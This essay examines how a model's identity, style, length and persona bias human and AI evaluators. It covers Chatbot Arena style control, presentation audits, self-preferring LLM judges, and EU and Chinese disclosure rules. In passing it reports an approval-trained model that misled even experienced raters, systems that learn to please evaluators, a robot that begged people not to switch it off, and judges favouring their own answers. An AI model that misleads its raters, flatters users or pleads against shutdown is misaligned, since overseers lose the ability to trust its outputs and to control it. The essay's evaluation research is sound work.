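Blinding hides from evaluators which system, or what kind of system, produced an output. This removes the effect of stated identity. In one experiment that labeled outputs, that effect seems to have nearly halved GPT-4's lead over human advice-writers. On the leaderboard described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), visitors learn the two models' names only after they vote.

Blinding fails if evaluators can work out the model's name, and the simplest way to do that is to ask it. Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, uses a language model to find conversations in which people tried this and discards those votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. They make up less than 4% of the total. The filter can't catch someone who recognises a model from its writing.

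Familiarity may also matter when the models' names are hidden. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into blind comparisons between two randomly chosen models. A model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the earlier replies in the conversation. People may have grown used to that organisation's style, or a related model may have been better at continuing the conversation. Arena now corrects for the advantage statistically.

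Blinding has few drawbacks in a test. It suits live supervision less well, because operators need to know which system they are watching so they can use its record to decide how closely to check it.

### Plain text and a separate rating page

Showing every answer in the same plain layout, at the same speed and without a face or voice, would remove the effects of those features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, tended to rank lower and did not consistently use Markdown, the marks that a chat window turns into headings and bold type. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

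Switching to a plain layout makes an answer harder to use if the original layout was helpful, as numbered steps are in a recipe. Removing tone is riskier, because someone has to reword the answer and may change its substance or delete hedges that evaluators could have used to decide which answers to check.

Collecting ratings on a separate page or device removes any politeness towards the machine that asks for them. This is cheap, but a company may get fewer ratings if people have to leave the conversation to give them. The politeness experiments provide little evidence that collecting ratings separately helps.

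### Checking the work itself

Running a program's tests or looking up a claim removes both leniency and missed errors, but only for the faults that the check covers. Checking has the best experimental support of the measures here, since models misled people much less often when researchers rewarded the models for being correct. But somebody has to find the right answer or write the tests, which takes a lot of work for a long report and may be impossible for personal advice.

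Developers can also record what happens during real work. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as whether people download the agent's files, express disapproval or ask it to try again. A cheerful tone influences these signals less easily than it influences votes, but they still depend on people, who may download a faulty file because the agent described it confidently.

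Such measures can also reward the wrong behavior. Arena's "steerability" score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model got more chances to score by making more mistakes and earned no credit for being right the first time. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge.

### Separate questions and better-trained raters

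A single question such as "Which answer is better?" mixes correctness with liking. Asking about them separately lets a developer see whether evaluators also judged a popular answer accurate. When the hospital robot failed, for example, politeness made readers like it more but hardly changed how they rated its help.

Asking evaluators to score each quality separately does not ensure that they judge each one independently. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The paper proposes scoring and ranking answers separately on each quality. This significantly improved evaluations by language models, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those by crowdworkers. A likely reason is the halo effect, in which an evaluator's impression of one quality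 influences their ratings of others.

Training is meant to make raters more sensitive to faults. Experience alone may not be enough, since a model trained on approval misled even experienced readers. Feedback seems more promising, because the quiz players got better at choosing between their AI partners as they learned the results of earlier questions.

A training course could plant errors in well-written answers and show raters which ones they missed. The course would need answers whose faults are already known, just as stochastic TAMER needs the true reward to correct a trainer's praise. Raters might also learn to find only the kinds of error the course covers.

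### Subtracting style from a leaderboard

If evaluators have already voted on answers with different styles, a leaderboard can try to remove the effect of style statistically. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the reward model described earlier. With a style term added, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + g × s))

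where q is A's lead in quality, s is A's lead in some feature of style, such as length, and g is how much voters care about that feature. Suppose A leads in quality by 0.5. If the two answers are equally long, A wins 62% of comparisons. If B's answer is longer and this puts A at a disadvantage of 0.8, the total is −0.3 and A wins only 43%.

The leaderboard calculates the quality gap from the votes. The function ln(P / (1 − P)) converts A's 62% vote share back into about 0.5 and its 43% share into about −0.3. The first figure is the quality gap, and the difference between the two, 0.8, is the effect of length. An equal mix of both kinds of comparison would give A 52% of the votes, so without the style term its lead would seem to be only 0.1.

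Real leaderboards separate quality from style for many models at once by finding the quality scores and style weights that best fit all the votes. If model B's answers are always longer than model A's, votes between the two can't show whether people preferred B's quality or its length, so the leaderboard's operators have to estimate the effect of length from other comparisons and assume that it is the same for A and B.

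LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the method to Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. It measured length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a gap of 20 words counts for more between short answers than between long ones. It also counted headings, lists and bold type. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, with headings and bold type lower still. The table shows some of the changes in rank.

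| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

These models are now old, but later results are similar. On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

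### When the correction fails

Style control can adjust only for measured features. The first version for Chatbot Arena left out emojis and tone. When Arena added them, Grok-3 and the chatty experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The earlier rankings were therefore probably due partly to style.

Leaving out one feature also distorts the estimated effects of the others. When LMSYS adjusted for formatting but not length, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, apparently because answers with more lists tend to be longer. Someone who saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate how much voters like lists.

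Automated tools could measure more of a persona. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for nine human-like cues in chatbots' answers, including empathy, validation and claims about a personal history. Two people each checked 150 answers. Both agreed with at least 94% of the model's labels for eight of the cues, but with only 83% and 87% for validation. High agreement is easy to reach when a cue is rare, because a detector that never reports it will nearly always be right. Anyone can try new features on past votes, because LMArena, as the company was then called, published its ranking code.

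When style and quality go together, more measurement doesn't separate their effects. A better answer may be longer because it includes a necessary step, and adjusting for length will then remove some of the credit for that step. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials, which could separate the two effects by lengthening some answers without adding content.

Adjusting for loading time may also remove credit that a model deserves. Scale AI found that people preferred slower answers and suggested that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason for longer, and the versions of Claude that did so won more often on hard questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and part of that drop may have been undeserved.

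The weights can also change with the task. Arena stopped using style control on its leaderboard for AI search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Even a perfect correction would estimate only which model people would prefer if both wrote in the same style, so the adjusted score would not account for content errors that voters miss.

### Auditing a persona

A developer can measure the effect of presentation by running a presentation audit, in which they show the same outputs to randomly assigned evaluators under different personas and compare the judgments. One group might read plain text while another reads the same text from a named character with a cartoon face. The outputs should include good answers and answers with known faults. Each evaluator should see only one persona, because people who see more than one may guess the purpose of the test.

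The audit needs enough people to detect a small effect. The number in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.2 the formula gives 392, and an exact calculation gives about 394. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

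Suppose evaluators pass 70% of good answers and 30% of faulty ones when they read plain text, but 80% and 42% when a character presents the answers. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.05 with plain text and 1.04 with the character, but the criterion (c) falls from 0 to −0.32. The character made evaluators more likely to pass both good and faulty answers, without making them worse at telling the two apart. If the developer had tested only good answers, the increase from 70% to 80% would have looked like an improvement in the evaluation.

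The result applies only to the personas, answers and evaluators in the audit, and it may differ between countries. An audit of fixed outputs also does not measure any change the persona makes to the answers themselves, so the developer should separately check whether the system is as accurate with the persona as without it.

### Do automated judges help?

Language models can rate far more answers than people can, and a model that reads only the transcript is not influenced by a robot's face. But automated judges still respond to how the text itself is presented. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes an early automated leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to 805 instructions. Its designers randomised the order of the answers but did not at first correct for length or style, because people had shown similar biases. An automated judge that matches human preferences may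 therefore also reproduce human biases.

Names can also sway automated judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post on each of ten topics. The same models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, true labels or false labels. False labels shifted the share of votes for a post's author by up to 50 percentage points, and ratings of quality by up to 12. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labelled correctly, but 18% when they were labelled "Gemini".

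A slight difference in ratings can change which post comes first, so the smaller change in ratings does not prove that detailed scoring resists bias. The experiment used only ten topics, and the paper reports no tests of statistical significance. It also states that judges favoured posts they believed were their own, but Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels and only 11% with true labels.

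In a larger study of newer models, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that names made little difference. They had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own work, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions.

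The researchers repeated the ranking with names visible on 200 of the questions. The average advantage was 1.15 positions with names and 1.24 without them, so blinding did not reduce self-preference and may have slightly increased it. In a separate test of 100 questions, removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges may have favoured a familiar style or way of reasoning, which remained visible when the names were hidden.

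The two studies differ in their models, tasks and labels, so they don't show that names don't affect newer judges. Ansari and colleagues used only true labels, and a false one might have had more effect. Doctors also hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody could tell whether a model that preferred its own answer was sometimes right.

Averaging rankings from several companies' judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If a model's own judge ranks its answer 1.22 positions too high, the average of an eight-judge panel shifts by only 0.15 positions. Leaving out that judge would remove the error, though related models from the same company may share its preferences. A panel doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. In the medical study, answers twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher, and the judges may have been partly rewarding length rather than useful detail.

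### Rules on disclosure and human-like services

Governments have begun to limit how AI systems can be presented. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Amendments in July 2026 postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, but Article 50 still applied from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The article also requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' output as artificial. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

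Disclosure corrects a false belief about a system's identity but doesn't change the system's face, voice or tone. It can also introduce a new bias, as it did in the experiments on medical advice. Evaluators who know that both answers came from an AI can still compare them without knowing which model wrote which.

China regulates the persona more directly. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users they are not talking to a real person and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been using the service. Providers must not cater to users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or offer virtual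 partners to minors.

The ban on excessive catering addresses a problem similar to that of systems that learn to please their evaluators. But the rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, where people often have to judge whether an AI's work is correct. The fines are only about $30,000 at most, although the authorities can also order a provider to stop a service. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the characters that users had created on their chatbots.

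### Should AI avoid seeming conscious?

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wants developers to avoid features that make AI seem conscious. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that companies could soon build AI that gives this impression by combining fluent language, a long memory and a distinct personality with claims to have experiences. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he worries that many people will believe they are and demand rights for them.

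Some of the robot experiments support his concern about the effect on people's judgment. Hotel guests seemed more forgiving of robots they thought could feel, and some people left a robot on when it begged them to. A system that never claimed to be afraid would probably be easier to judge and to stop. Critics can reply that a rule against mentioning feelings would hide them if an AI system ever had any. However, claims about feelings are weak evidence either way, because developers can train a model to make or avoid them.

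Another objection is that a plain persona may serve some users worse. In Arena's analysis of tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost on average to every other tone except the mildly negative. Votes measure what people like rather than what helps them, and the more positive answers may also have been better in other ways. But people also found a cold chatbot less useful, and someone anxious about a diagnosis may stop asking questions if the replies seem indifferent.

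This objection applies more strongly to making every chatbot neutral than to Suleyman's proposal, because a chatbot can be patient and encouraging without claiming to have feelings. Researchers could vary warmth and claims of feeling separately, then measure whether users understood the advice and noticed its mistakes. A developer could also keep a warm persona for users and have evaluators judge plain text, but would still have to check the accuracy of the warm version's answers.
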